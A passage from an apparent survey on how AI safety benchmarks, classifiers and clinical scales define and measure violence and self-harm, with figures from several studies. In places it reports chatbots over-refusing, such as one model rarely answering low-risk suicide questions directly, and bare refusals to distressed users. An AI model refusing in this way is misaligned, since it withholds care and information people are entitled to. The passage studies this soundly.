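Benchmarks differ most in how they classify threats. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) includes threats of physical harm in its definition of violent crimes. *Video-SafetyBench* (2025), whose definition of violent crimes closely follows Llama Guard's, lists threats and intimidation under "personal crimes" instead. *MultiBreak* (2026), a multi-turn benchmark, excludes threats without physical action from violence and puts them with hateful and harassing speech. It also excludes calls for physical violence from that hate category, although Kennedy and colleagues place such calls near the top of their hate scale. If a chatbot often wrote threats, this would raise its violence rate in one benchmark and its hate rate in another.

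Victims' reports of violence are even harder to classify. Egal and Taskin found no category for someone who tells a chatbot that another person is hurting them. Microsoft puts personal experiences of violence at the low level, which it describes as "mild harmful material". A strict filter could therefore flag a woman's message that her husband had hit her.

Some of these kinds of content are also harder to detect than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which summarizes how well a classifier finds true cases without raising false alarms. A perfect score is 1. OpenAI's classifier scored 0.875 for violence, 0.725 for illicit/violent and 0.637 for harassment/threatening, compared with 0.790 for hate. Violence may have scored higher than hate partly because depictions of violence usually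 contain obvious words, such as "stabbed". But the measure also tends to rise with the share of true cases in the test data, so the gaps are only a rough guide to difficulty.

### How broad the concept should be

The World Health Organization (WHO) gave a much broader definition in its 2002 *World report on violence and health*. It defines violence as the deliberate use of physical force or power, actual or threatened, against oneself, another person or a community. The act must cause, or be very likely to cause, injury, death, psychological harm, maldevelopment or deprivation. The report divides violence into three types. Self-directed violence covers suicidal behaviour and self-abuse. Interpersonal violence occurs within families or between individuals in the community. Collective violence is committed by states, armed groups and other large groups pursuing social, political or economic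 aims.

Under the WHO definition, self-harm is therefore a form of violence. Some researchers classify it similarly. Jo and colleagues, for example, counted suicide and eating disorders as physical harm in their study of YouTube videos. Most AI safety taxonomies, including those of OpenAI, Microsoft and Llama Guard, separate self-harm from violence. A developer who keeps the categories separate but uses the WHO definition of violence would count self-harm twice.

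Philosophers and peace researchers have argued over a similar boundary. On a narrow view, violence is physical force used to injure or kill. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist, rejected this view in 1969. He thought violence was present whenever people's physical and mental lives fell short of what was achievable, even if nobody intended it. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was probably unavoidable, but one today would count as violence because the world has the medicine to prevent it. Galtung called this structural violence because it is built into how a society distributes power and resources. He worried that a society could be called peaceful under the narrow definition while it let people die of preventable causes.

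Critics of the broad view, such as the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, reply that it groups wrongs with different causes and remedies. Shooting a patient and underfunding a clinic may both cause death, but police can respond only to the shooting. The narrow view also makes measurement easier. An annotator can recognise a punch described in a text, but would need to know a lot about economics and medicine to decide whether a budget cut caused avoidable deaths.

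The WHO definition lies between these positions. Its references to "power" and deprivation extend it beyond physical force, but the act must still be intentional. AI taxonomies span the same range. *PsychoSafe* (2026) includes psychological violence, whereas *Don't Command, Cultivate* excludes emotional abuse and *MultiBreak* covers only physical harm. If a user asks a chatbot for ways to humiliate an employee until she resigns, the request counts as violence in the first taxonomy but not in the other two.

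The narrow view of violence is better for a benchmark that already has categories for harassment and discrimination, because a broad view would count many of the same responses twice. The harms that the narrow view leaves out are not necessarily less serious.

### Whether violent prompts form one group

Violence may not be a single construct, because researchers who divide it into finer groups include quite different kinds of content. *Opir* (2026), a safety classifier, divides "violence and physical harm" into violent instructions, weapons and explosives, threats to public safety, extremist violence, and dangerous acts, each with six further labels. The dangerous acts include stunts and unsafe workplace practices, which need not involve any wish to hurt someone. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) has separate concepts for assault, threats, weapons, killing,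 torture and gore. Researchers chose both sets of divisions, so the divisions show how people think about violence rather than how prompts naturally group.

*A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) counted existing prompts for image generators. Its 3,790 prompts on violence and extremism fell into six subcategories, while its 8,660 prompts on hate and toxicity fell into three. Within the violence category, violent acts had 1,511 prompts, about 40% of the total, and weapons had 67, less than 2%. An overall rate for violence based on these prompts would therefore give very little information about weapons.

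Software can also group texts without being given the categories. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to do this with conversations. In a test on synthetic conversations, the tool split those known to glorify violence and extremism across several clusters, including ones about extremist, racist and terrorist organisations. The cluster about racist organisations suggests that some of this material could just as well be classed as hate.

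This is fairly weak evidence that violence is several constructs. Clustering software groups texts by similarity of content, so it would also split a coherent category that covered several topics. The clusters also don't show that violent prompts divide by what the user is doing, such as planning an attack or role-playing one. That division would matter more for safety, because the two call for very different responses. A stronger test would check whether chatbots that do badly on one kind of violent prompt also do badly on the others.

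### A dataset of violent threats

In *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025) tried to build a violence measure from an explicit definition. Their Internet Violence Study dataset (InViS) has 30,000 posts, split about equally among Reddit, the right-wing platform Parler and a forum for "incels", an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of relationships.

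One test for violent posts, adapted from the WHO definition of violence, requires a threat or actual use of physical force or power that is highly likely to cause some kind of harm. "I am going to kill you" passes even if the writer lives on another continent, because the threat itself is likely to cause psychological harm. A call for the United States to invade Canada fails if an ordinary user makes it, because that person has no power over the army, but the same words from the president could pass. A racist boast about theft fails because it involves no force, and news reports of killings fail because they don't endorse the violence.

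That last rule leaves it unclear whether praise for violence counts. The reason for excluding news suggests that a post endorsing a killing should count, but calling an attacker a hero neither threatens nor uses force. The definition still includes violence against oneself, although the two subtypes that the coders labelled, political and sexual violence, mostly involve harm to others.

Three coders labelled every post after several rounds of training, and the majority label counted. They found 243 violent posts, or 0.81%. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.48, which Chen and colleagues describe as moderate. The coders disagreed on 676 posts, which is about 2.3% of the total but nearly three times the number of violent posts. At most 243 of these disagreements can have ended with a violent label, so if all of them were about whether a post was violent, at least 433 posts got one vote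 for violent and two against. Many of the disputes were about implied threats, jokes, and hypothetical statements of the form "if this happens, people should do that".

Chen and colleagues then tested whether a simple classifier trained on either InViS or an older set of YouTube comments would work on the other. The older set also drew on the WHO definition but counted expressions of sympathy with violence as violent. They used equal numbers of violent and nonviolent items in each set, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

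| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InViS | InViS | 73.6% |
| YouTube | InViS | 68.0% |
| YouTube | YouTube | 82.2% |
| InViS | YouTube | 72.3% |

The losses of 6 and 10 percentage points are smaller than many reported for hate speech classifiers, though the studies used different measures and kinds of classifier. Chen and colleagues take the result as a sign that violent language shares features across platforms. But their classifier only counted words, so it may have learned mainly that violent posts often contain words like "kill". It missed many euphemisms and historical references, such as mentions of guillotines.

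The balanced test also makes the classifier look far more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose it is right 73.6% of the time for both violent and non-violent posts. Among 10,000 posts with the natural rate of violence, 81 would be violent, and the classifier would catch about 60 of them. It would also flag about 2,600 non-violent posts, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

InViS improves on a one-sentence definition because outsiders can see the rule, the exclusions and the disagreements. However, it measures threats on social media, and chatbots seldom threaten people. It does not cover most of what a violence benchmark tests for, such as help with planning an attack.

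### Severity levels

Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, defined severity levels for chatbot responses on 11 topics, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. They began with seven questions that apply to every topic, such as whether the response discusses, instructs or endorses, whether it affects one person or a whole group, and whether it is graphic. They worked with ethics specialists to turn the answers into four levels above a safe level of 0.

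| Level | Examples for violent crime |
|---|---|
| 1 | Statistics and news reports that are not graphic |
| 2 | Fiction with violence that is not extremely graphic, and personal accounts of violence |
| 3 | Threats, instructions for hurting someone, graphic accounts of violent crimes, and references to known shootings without endorsement |
| 4 | Praise for violence, plans for an attack, and terrorist propaganda |

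These levels separate the novel, the news report and the praise, which a yes-or-no label can't do. Yin and colleagues also found that a classifier's confidence that a response is unsafe was only weakly related to how severe the response was. Evaluators therefore can't use the classifier's probabilities as a severity scale.

Yin and colleagues' violence scale combines seven separate qualities into one number, and the order of its levels is debatable. A single sentence praising a murderer is at level 4, while practical instructions for injuring someone can stay at level 3. Microsoft's *Harm categories*, which Yin and colleagues drew on, also ranks glorification above instructions. On its scale from 0 to 7, direct instructions for hurting people are at level 5, very gory descriptions and mass killings at level 6, and the glorification of extreme violence at level 7. Microsoft intends the scale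 to reflect the consequences of showing the content. This order makes some sense if the main worry is a reader's distress, but if the worry is that someone will get hurt, the instructions should probably rank above the gore.

Kennedy and colleagues could check the order of their hate items against thousands of ratings, but neither Microsoft nor Yin and colleagues report a comparable test of their violence levels. The topic labels in *BingoGuard* also do not fully match its levels. Threats appear at level 3 of violent crime, but the list of subtopics puts "intimidation and threaten" under non-violent illegal activity and "threatening words" under profanity. Still, the violence, hate and self-harm levels in *BingoGuard* all come from the same procedure, so violence is no less developed than hate in this system.

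### What criminal law and threat assessment supply

Violence is poorly defined as a category, even though legislatures and courts have spent centuries defining violent crimes. AI researchers use the detailed lists of acts in criminal law. *LJ-Bench* (2026) takes its 76 types of crime from earlier benchmarks, California law and the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes. For *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025), legal experts used official definitions to sort offences in China and the United States into violent and non-violent ones.

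Lists of violent crimes don't all agree, though. The FBI's definition, as quoted in *WCLD* (2023), a dataset of Wisconsin criminal cases, counts four offences as violent: murder and nonnegligent manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery, and aggravated assault. Vidgen and colleagues don't list robbery among violent crimes, and they include physical assault whether or not it is aggravated. *Don't Command, Cultivate* puts every sexual crime in another category. A violent crime rate from a chatbot test therefore covers a different set of acts from the rate in FBI statistics.

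A larger difficulty is that criminal law defines what people do, while a benchmark scores what a chatbot writes. Legal rules about speech help only in part, because they depend heavily on the speaker's state of mind and the circumstances. In the United States, the state can punish incitement only if the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. To convict someone of making a threat, prosecutors must show that the speaker was at least reckless about how others would take it. It is unclear what recklessness would mean for a chatbot. Annotators also have no legal standard for how specific advice must be before it "enables" an assault, or for whether a chatbot should answer a crime novelist but refuse the same question from a stranger with a grudge.

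Legal categories of violence are easier to apply to what an AI system does than to what it writes. *VirtualCrime* (2026) gives AI agents criminal objectives in simulated settings and rates each turn for force against a person and damage to property. It keeps the two scales separate, as the Model Penal Code does, because a level of force has no equivalent level of damage. Killing a patient by adjusting an infusion pump still counts as lethal force. Evaluators can apply the force scale because the simulation shows what happened to the victim, whereas they usually can't tell whether anyone was hurt after an ordinary chatbot response.

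Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person is likely to become violent. Professionals have developed structured guides, such as the HCR-20, which covers 20 factors in a person's history, present condition and future circumstances. They also distinguish between making a threat and posing one, because many people who threaten others never attack, and some attackers give their target no warning. This knowledge could improve how chatbots respond to users who seem dangerous. But an assessor normally relies on interviews, records and repeated contact, while a benchmark may supply only one message.

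*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gives a careful definition of this narrower kind. Its coding rule covers messages in which a user threatens, plans or wants to commit physical violence against someone else, now or in the future, and it includes requests for methods. It excludes fiction, role-play, metaphors, past intentions, self-harm and violence towards the chatbot. The rule would be enough to classify the threat to Daniel Price and the battle scene, and probably the question about the neighbour, because it covers only a user's intent to harm others and leaves depictions, praise and the chatbot's own response to other rules.

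## Self-harm between clinical scales and content labels

Clinicians have structured scales for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, yet many safety taxonomies give self-harm a single sentence. Criminal law was of limited use for violence because it defines what people do, not what a chatbot writes. Clinical scales have a similar drawback because they describe a person's state, but with self-harm that person is often the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

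### What publishers mean by self-harm

Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4 cover responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse acts of intentional self-harm", as quoted by Egal and Taskin. MLCommons uses the same three verbs in its AILuminate results. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, adds eating disorders in its summary, and notes that the full AILuminate definition also sets out acceptable and unacceptable responses. Someone with anorexia who asks for an extreme diet may not intend to injure themselves, so a response that provides one might be covered only by the wording that includes eating disorders.

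OpenAI divides the category into three labels:

- **Self-harm** covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, including suicide and eating disorders.
- **Self-harm/intent** covers speakers who say that they are harming themselves or intend to.
- **Self-harm/instructions** covers encouragement to commit such acts, as well as instructions and advice.

This is more than most publishers offer, though encouragement appears under two of the labels. The wording of the intent label also leaves out some messages that clinicians would count as suicidal thoughts. For example, "I wish I wouldn't wake up tomorrow" describes no act and states no intention. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier scored 0.826 for intent, 0.673 for instructions and 0.790 for hate on the same measure, so hate is not clearly easier to detect than self-harm.

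Microsoft defines self-harm as language about physical actions intended to injure one's own body or kill oneself. Its short list of what the category includes has two entries, eating disorders and "Bullying and intimidation". The second entry also appears in Microsoft's list for violence. It belongs under self-harm because the medium severity level covers bullying that incites someone to harm themselves. A reader who saw only the short list could reasonably classify any threat from a bully as self-harm.

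Those levels also show that at least one publisher provides more than a single sentence. But they rank text by how harmful it is to show, so they can group very different statements together. The medium level includes both a wish to die and mockery of people who have survived a suicide attempt. Seeking professional help is at the low level, so a developer who sets the filter to act from that level upwards could block a request for a therapist. Microsoft's guide describes that setting as the least restrictive, although it flags the most content.

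### Thoughts, acts and injury without intent to die

Suicidal ideation means thinking about ending one's life or wishing to be dead. It can be a passing wish not to wake up, a detailed plan, or anything in between. Suicidal behaviour means acting on such thoughts, including preparations and attempts. Non-suicidal self-injury means deliberately injuring oneself without wishing to die, often for relief from overwhelming feelings.

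*VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of indirect messages about distress, keeps self-injury separate from suicidal intent because one is not automatically evidence of the other. The highest of its three levels for self-injury includes injuries that could kill by accident. Most content labels don't separate self-injury from suicidal intent. For example, responses about self-injury and responses about suicide both fall under "intentional self-harm" in Llama Guard's wording.

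The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale is one of the best-known clinical instruments for suicidal ideation and behaviour. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Patil, Tao and Gedhu, 2025) reproduces its short screening version, which has six questions. The first asks whether the person has wished to be dead or not to wake up, and the second whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves. If the answer to the second is yes, the interviewer asks whether they have thought about how, had some intention of acting, and worked out a plan that they mean to carry out. These five questions concern the past month.

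In the sixth question, the interviewer asks whether the person has done, started or prepared anything to end their life, first over their lifetime and then in the past three months. The interviewer asks this even if the person has denied any suicidal thoughts, so behaviour is assessed separately rather than only as the step after planning. The form marks intention, a plan, and behaviour in the past three months as high risk.

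*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) adapts these distinctions to four levels for social media posts, called Indicator, Ideation, Behavior and Attempt. Indicator covers posts that mention suicide without any sign that the writer is at risk, such as a post expressing worry about a friend. The table lists these levels beside the others, following the published wording of each.

| What the person expresses | Columbia screener | Krishnan and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Microsoft |
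|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wish to be dead | Question 1 | Ideation | Suicidal, level 1 | Medium |
| Thoughts of suicide, with no method in mind | Question 2 | Ideation | Suicidal, level 2 | Medium |
| Thoughts about how | Question 3 | Behavior | Suicidal, level 3 | Medium |
| Some intention, but no plan | Question 4, high risk | Behavior | Suicidal, level 4 | Medium |
| A plan and the intention to carry it out | Question 5, high risk | Behavior, or Attempt if immediate | Suicidal, level 5 | Medium |
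| A past attempt | Question 6, high risk if within three months | Attempt | Suicidal, level 5 | Low or medium |
| Self-injury with no wish to die | No question | No clear level | Self-injury, levels 1 to 3 | Low or medium |

Microsoft's filter can't distinguish a fleeting wish from a firm plan unless the person also asks about methods. The clinical schemes also disagree with each other. The Columbia screener classifies thinking about how to die as ideation, but Krishnan and colleagues put it in the higher category of "Behavior" because a clinician would respond more urgently. Terms borrowed from a well-known scale may therefore change meaning.

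### What the Columbia scale can and can't predict

In 2011, Kelly Posner and colleagues published initial findings on the Columbia scale's validity and internal consistency (how closely answers to related questions correlate), based on three multisite studies with adolescents and adults. Clinicians and researchers now widely use the scale to describe how severe someone's suicidal thoughts and behaviour are.

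Predicting who will die is another matter. Krishnan and colleagues cite two reviews, from 2016 and 2020, for the finding that clinical risk instruments balance missed cases against false alarms poorly. The reviews concern such instruments in general rather than the Columbia scale alone. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 patients will die by suicide within a year, and that a scale correctly flags 80% of them and correctly clears 80% of everyone else. It flags 80 patients who will die and 19,980 who won't:

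80 ÷ (80 + 19,980) ≈ 0.4%

Only about one flagged patient in 250 would die, even though the scale is right 80% of the time in both groups.

This is a serious objection to using a score as a forecast, but a much weaker one to using it as a description. A nurse who learns that a patient has a plan knows something important about the patient today, whatever happens over the next year. Under Messick's rule that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, "this person reports a plan" may be a sound interpretation of an answer, even if the same answer is very weak evidence that "this person will attempt suicide".

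### Harmful text, a person at risk and a good reply

A "self-harm" row in a results table could refer to any of three constructs. The first is harmful text, which could lead a reader towards self-harm. The second is the risk to the user, which the evaluator infers from what the user writes. The third is how well the chatbot responds to a user at risk. Researchers have confused at least the first two. Krishnan and colleagues point out that some datasets for "suicide content detection" grade how harmful a post is to its readers, while others grade the danger to its author.

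Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "Everyone would have an easier year if I weren't around", and it replies only, "I can't help with that." The reply promotes nothing, endorses nothing and gives no instructions, so its text passes under every definition above. The danger to the user is unclear, because the message might express a passive wish to die or exhaustion at being a burden on a busy family. The reply is poor care because it doesn't acknowledge what the person said, ask what they meant or mention anyone who could help.

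A better reply might say that this sounds painful and ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide, but that reply contains words that filters detect. OpenAI warns developers that its service may flag even a refusal or a careful reply if it mentions harmful content. A measure of text could therefore rank the two replies in the wrong order, and a company that used that measure to improve its chatbot would be training the chatbot to be curt.

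The opposite mistake is to treat every mention of suicide as a sign of danger. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier test with 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. They compared Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, with six general-purpose models. On the very low-risk questions, three versions of GPT-5 always answered directly, while Ash did so 5.25% of the time. On the high-risk questions, Ash never answered directly, while the GPT-5 versions did so in 34% to 79% of cases on average. An evaluator who counted only dangerous answers would credit Ash for its caution but miss how rarely it gave direct answers to harmless questions.

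Harmful text also comes in more than one kind. In another of the repeated tests, Stamatis and colleagues asked the models for potentially harmful content about suicide and self-harm and, separately, about eating disorders.

| Model | Harmful responses, suicide and self-harm | Harmful responses, eating disorders |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 35.1% |
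| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 54.0% |

In the table, every model did worse on eating disorder prompts than on the other kind, and Gemini 3 Flash did almost five times worse. OpenAI, Microsoft and AILuminate all count eating disorders as self-harm, so a benchmark's self-harm rate could depend heavily on its share of eating disorder prompts. Gemini also did better than DeepSeek on one kind of prompt and worse on the other.

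### Grading the risk in a message

Since January 2026, a California law has required operators of companion chatbots to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and to refer users who express it to crisis services. Many developers already run a moderation filter, which raises the question of whether its scores would meet the measurement requirement.

To test this, Krishnan and colleagues collected 516 posts by hand over one week in May 2026 from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. Jungjin Kim, a psychiatrist and one of the three researchers, assigned each post to one of the four levels. The levels correspond to what a clinician would do next. For example, Ideation calls for a conversation and a safety plan, whereas Attempt is an emergency. Two psychiatrists who had not helped write the scheme relabelled 20 of the posts, and their labels never differed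 from Kim's, or from each other's, by more than one level.

The team converted self-harm scores from OpenAI's moderation service into grades by choosing cut-off points between the four levels. The better of two versions reached a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.395, against 0.238 for random guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model, reached 0.562 with a prompt that described the levels in clinical terms. When the moderation-based grades were wrong, they were mostly too high. This method rated 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts as Attempt. A service that acted on these grades would send emergency help to many people who needed a conversation instead.

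The moderation service did much better at separating the two lower levels from the two higher ones, with an F1 of 0.860. This sounds impressive until one looks at the mix of posts. The two higher levels made up 335 of the 516, so a program that called every post high-risk would be right 65% of the time and miss nothing, which gives

F1 = (2 × 0.65 × 1) ÷ (0.65 + 1) ≈ 0.79

The service beat that by only 0.07. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat it by less, and several of the other prompted models fell below it.

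There are good reasons not to attribute all of this to the filter. OpenAI designed its scores to measure confidence that content belongs in a category, not how severe it is. The researchers also set the cut-off points by eye, so better ones may exist. More importantly, Kim wrote the scheme, labelled the posts and wrote the best-performing prompt. Kim finished the scheme and the prompt before labelling anything, but a model that follows the prompt will still tend to agree with Kim's labels. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge this and want a second clinical team to write its own scheme and relabel the posts. They also didn't test a plain prompt without clinical definitions, so the gain might come simply from using a general-purpose model.

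The comparison held up on 405 short statements written by a clinician. Agreement with the intended levels was 0.80 to 0.90 for the prompted models and about 0.40 for the moderation service, measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more than small ones.

Every system did worst on Ideation, where the best F1 was 0.324. Posts about hopelessness or feeling like a burden can express suicidal thinking or ordinary misery, and it is often unclear from the text which it is. Indirect messages to a chatbot are likely to be ambiguous in the same way.

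Patil and colleagues got better results with the Columbia questions themselves. Trained psychologists and Columbia assessors scored about 1,200 short posts from the same forum from 0 to 6, with a kappa of 0.82. The best of five language models, all now old, matched their score 73% of the time, and most errors were between neighbouring levels. However, the single score leaves out how recent an attempt was, so a writer whose only attempt was ten years ago could score 6, the maximum. The original form marks an attempt as high-risk only if it happened in the past three months.

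### An audit of real conversations

Forum posts differ from messages to a chatbot, and test prompts are often blunter than real ones. Stamatis and colleagues therefore also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

The Ash chatbot is trained to offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. For the audit, a language model flagged 800 conversations that might contain either. The classifier had caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the remaining 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had still offered a crisis line or similar help in 77 of those 80. The three failures all involved self-injury, not suicide.

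Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. That denominator lowers the rate because it includes 264 conversations that turned out to contain no such risk. Among the conversations that the classifier missed and clinicians confirmed, the rate was 3 in 80, or 3.75%. Both figures are correct, but the first mostly reflects how readily the audit's model raises a flag, while the second measures how often the chatbot fails after the classifier, its backup, has missed the risk.

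The audit could also have missed conversations that its own model never flagged. To check, clinicians read 600 random conversations without knowing how the model had rated them. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600, the true failure rate across all conversations is probably below 0.5%. But six cases are too few to show how well the system handles people at risk. The share of such cases that the model catches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

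The audit's definition of success is narrow. In one of the three failures, Ash talked a user out of self-injury without mentioning a crisis line, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. A cold reply that ended with a crisis line's phone number would have counted as a success. This measure is easy to apply consistently and is a sensible minimum for someone in immediate danger, but it shows little about whether the rest of the conversation helped.

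Real users also hide what they mean. One devised a code of symbols and colours for self-harm and the strength of the urge. Ash's classifier did not flag a later message written only in this code. Checking that message alone against a list of explicit terms would not have caught it, but someone who had read the earlier conversation would have understood it.

### Judging the reply

Tan and colleagues built *VEILED-SH* to test how chatbots respond to indirect language. Its 10,003 prompts come mostly from Singaporean forums, and many use local slang or euphemisms, such as "sewer slide" for suicide. Some prompts keep the wording of the original post, while a language model rewrote the others as an opening message to a support chatbot, a search query or an answer on an intake form. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and found that about 10% had changed how serious the message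 was.

The labels separate what the message expresses, why the person may be saying it, and what a good response would do. A response can do several things at once, such as offer support, ask a clarifying question, give advice or direct the person to other help. Ten mental health experts reviewed the scheme. They stressed asking questions when a single message leaves the situation unclear, and warned against assuming that refusal is always suitable.

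Three clinicians and three peer-support workers then labelled the same 30 messages. Tan and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the total number of different labels they used. If one recommends support and a question, and the other recommends support and a referral, they share one of three labels and score 0.33. The average was 0.545 among the clinicians and 0.507 among the peer-support workers. These figures cover labels for both the message and the response, so they don't show how much of the disagreement was about how to respond.

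Tan and colleagues built an automated stand-in for each of six people, who could not label 10,003 prompts themselves. They used the stand-ins to judge five chatbots on 2,001 of the prompts. The same replies from GPT-5.6 Terra passed 90.5% of the time with one peer-support stand-in and 64.8% with another. Pass rates with the clinicians' stand-ins ranged from 37.0% to 77.7%. Some stand-ins had more requirements than others, and a reply passed only if it met every requirement a stand-in had. When Tan and colleagues instead counted the share of requirements met, the gap between the two peer-support stand-ins shrank from 25.7 percentage points to 10.7.

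Refusal appeared in only 55 of the 6,003 recommendations from the peer-support stand-ins (0.9%) and 316 of the 6,003 from the clinicians' (5.3%). The bare refusal to the person who thought everyone would have an easier year would therefore almost always fail. The chatbots offered support in at least 90% of the cases that called for it, but asked a clarifying question in only 60% to 82.5% of the cases that called for one. These results depend on stand-ins that learned from 30 examples each, and Tan and colleagues say that practitioners still need to rate the replies themselves.

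OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists compare more than 1,800 model responses about serious mental health problems. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If about half of the responses were desirable, chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

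Clinicians seem to agree much more when they assess the user than when they assess the chatbot's reply. The reviewers in the Ash audit agreed on 97% of the conversations they read. Since they confirmed a risk in roughly a quarter of those conversations, kappa would be about 0.9. The psychiatrists who checked Kim's labels also agreed almost perfectly, though on only 20 posts. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, and spotting that a conversation mentions self-injury is easier than grading a paragraph of advice. Still, the gap suggests that what a chatbot should say is the least settled part of the self-harm category.

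The choice of construct also affects how much a model appears to improve. OpenAI tested the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 in two ways. One test, described in an OpenAI report on the update, checks only whether the output is something OpenAI's policy forbids. On prompts where users express an intent to harm themselves, the score rose from 87.4% to 93.3%. The other test checks whether a response follows OpenAI's detailed account of desired behaviour. Its score for suicide and self-harm rose from 77% to 91%. The tests used different prompts, so the difference in improvement may not be entirely due to the standard. But a reader who saw only the first test's scores would think the August version had much less to fix.

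Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and built a small one of their own. It tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, including teenagers who reveal the problem indirectly, through role-play or over several messages. They weighted each scenario by severity, using four levels from a clinical assessment tool for young people, which experts converted to weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A language model scored each reply on five skills from a scale of therapists' competence, such as building trust and responding to what the person needs.

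This is one of the few designs that measure both the seriousness of the situation and the quality of the reply. Its weak point is the model used as a judge, which gave exactly the same rating as an expert on 23 of 30 sampled items (77%). With a sample that small, true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. Most of the disagreements arose when the expert inferred a meaning that the words didn't state, and interpreting indirect disclosures requires that skill.

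Yu and colleagues also combine these scores with estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot and how common each problem is. They estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol in suicide-attempt scenarios is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. Both models fell below a "good" standard in 12.5% of cases, so the difference comes mainly from ChatGPT's much larger audience. They describe these figures as illustrations of possible exposure, not counts of teenagers who came to harm.

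### Using an interview scale on a single message

Clinical scales are hard to apply to messages because clinicians made them for interviews. On the Columbia screener, "no plan" means that the person said no when asked about a plan, but in a message it usually means that the subject didn't come up. An annotator who treats a missing answer as a no will rate some people too low, and one who guesses at what they left out will record symptoms without evidence. The annotator also doesn't have the person's history, tone of voice or anyone else's account.

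Krishnan and colleagues accept most of this. They say their labels record a psychiatrist's judgement of a text and do not measure suicide risk, and nobody knows what happened to the people who wrote the posts. Tan and colleagues also don't claim to establish anyone's clinical state. Their annotators label only what the message supports and can mark the reason behind it as unknown.

Within those limits, the clinical distinctions are still useful. An annotator can often tell from the text whether someone is writing about themselves or a friend, about last night or ten years ago, about a wish or a plan. Recording this doesn't require a diagnosis, and a chatbot should respond differently in each case. A team from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab took this approach for MLCommons, grading AILuminate's self-harm prompts by the level of suicidal ideation they show so that annotators could judge each response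 against the user's state. MLCommons plans to add these grades to a future version of the benchmark.

A chatbot, unlike an annotator, can also ask the person questions. If a message leaves it unclear whether the person has a plan, a good reply may be the question an interviewer would ask next. Evaluators could then score whether the chatbot asked it and responded sensibly to the answer, without deciding how suicidal the person was. This requires a test with more than one exchange, which about two-thirds of the safety benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues don't have.

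## Explanations for the uneven development of the categories

Some developers have treated the three categories alike. Microsoft's filter has four severity levels for each, and *BingoGuard* used one procedure to set the levels for all of them. The uneven development is clearer in public research, where hate has a tested scale and many datasets. At least five overlapping explanations are plausible.

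### What the dataset counts show

Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, counted 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages, using the term broadly to include offensive language and some harassment. Other reviews they cite covered 64, 75 and 492 datasets, which suggests that the count depends heavily on how reviewers search and what they count as hate.

The nearest figure for self-harm comes from *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur et al., 2026), which found 45 datasets of mental health text, 11 of which covered suicide or suicidal thoughts. This review left out social media, while more than half of the 135 hate datasets came from Twitter, so comparing the two counts would greatly exaggerate the gap. There seems to be no similar review of violence datasets. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets on the safety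 of language models, but sorted them by purpose, such as measuring bias, rather than by type of harm.

A fairer comparison applies one method to several categories. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) did this for 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*. They checked whether each category had native text (written by people in that language) or only translations.

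| Category | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Culturally adapted translation only | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Culturally adapted translation only | Native and translated |
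| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |

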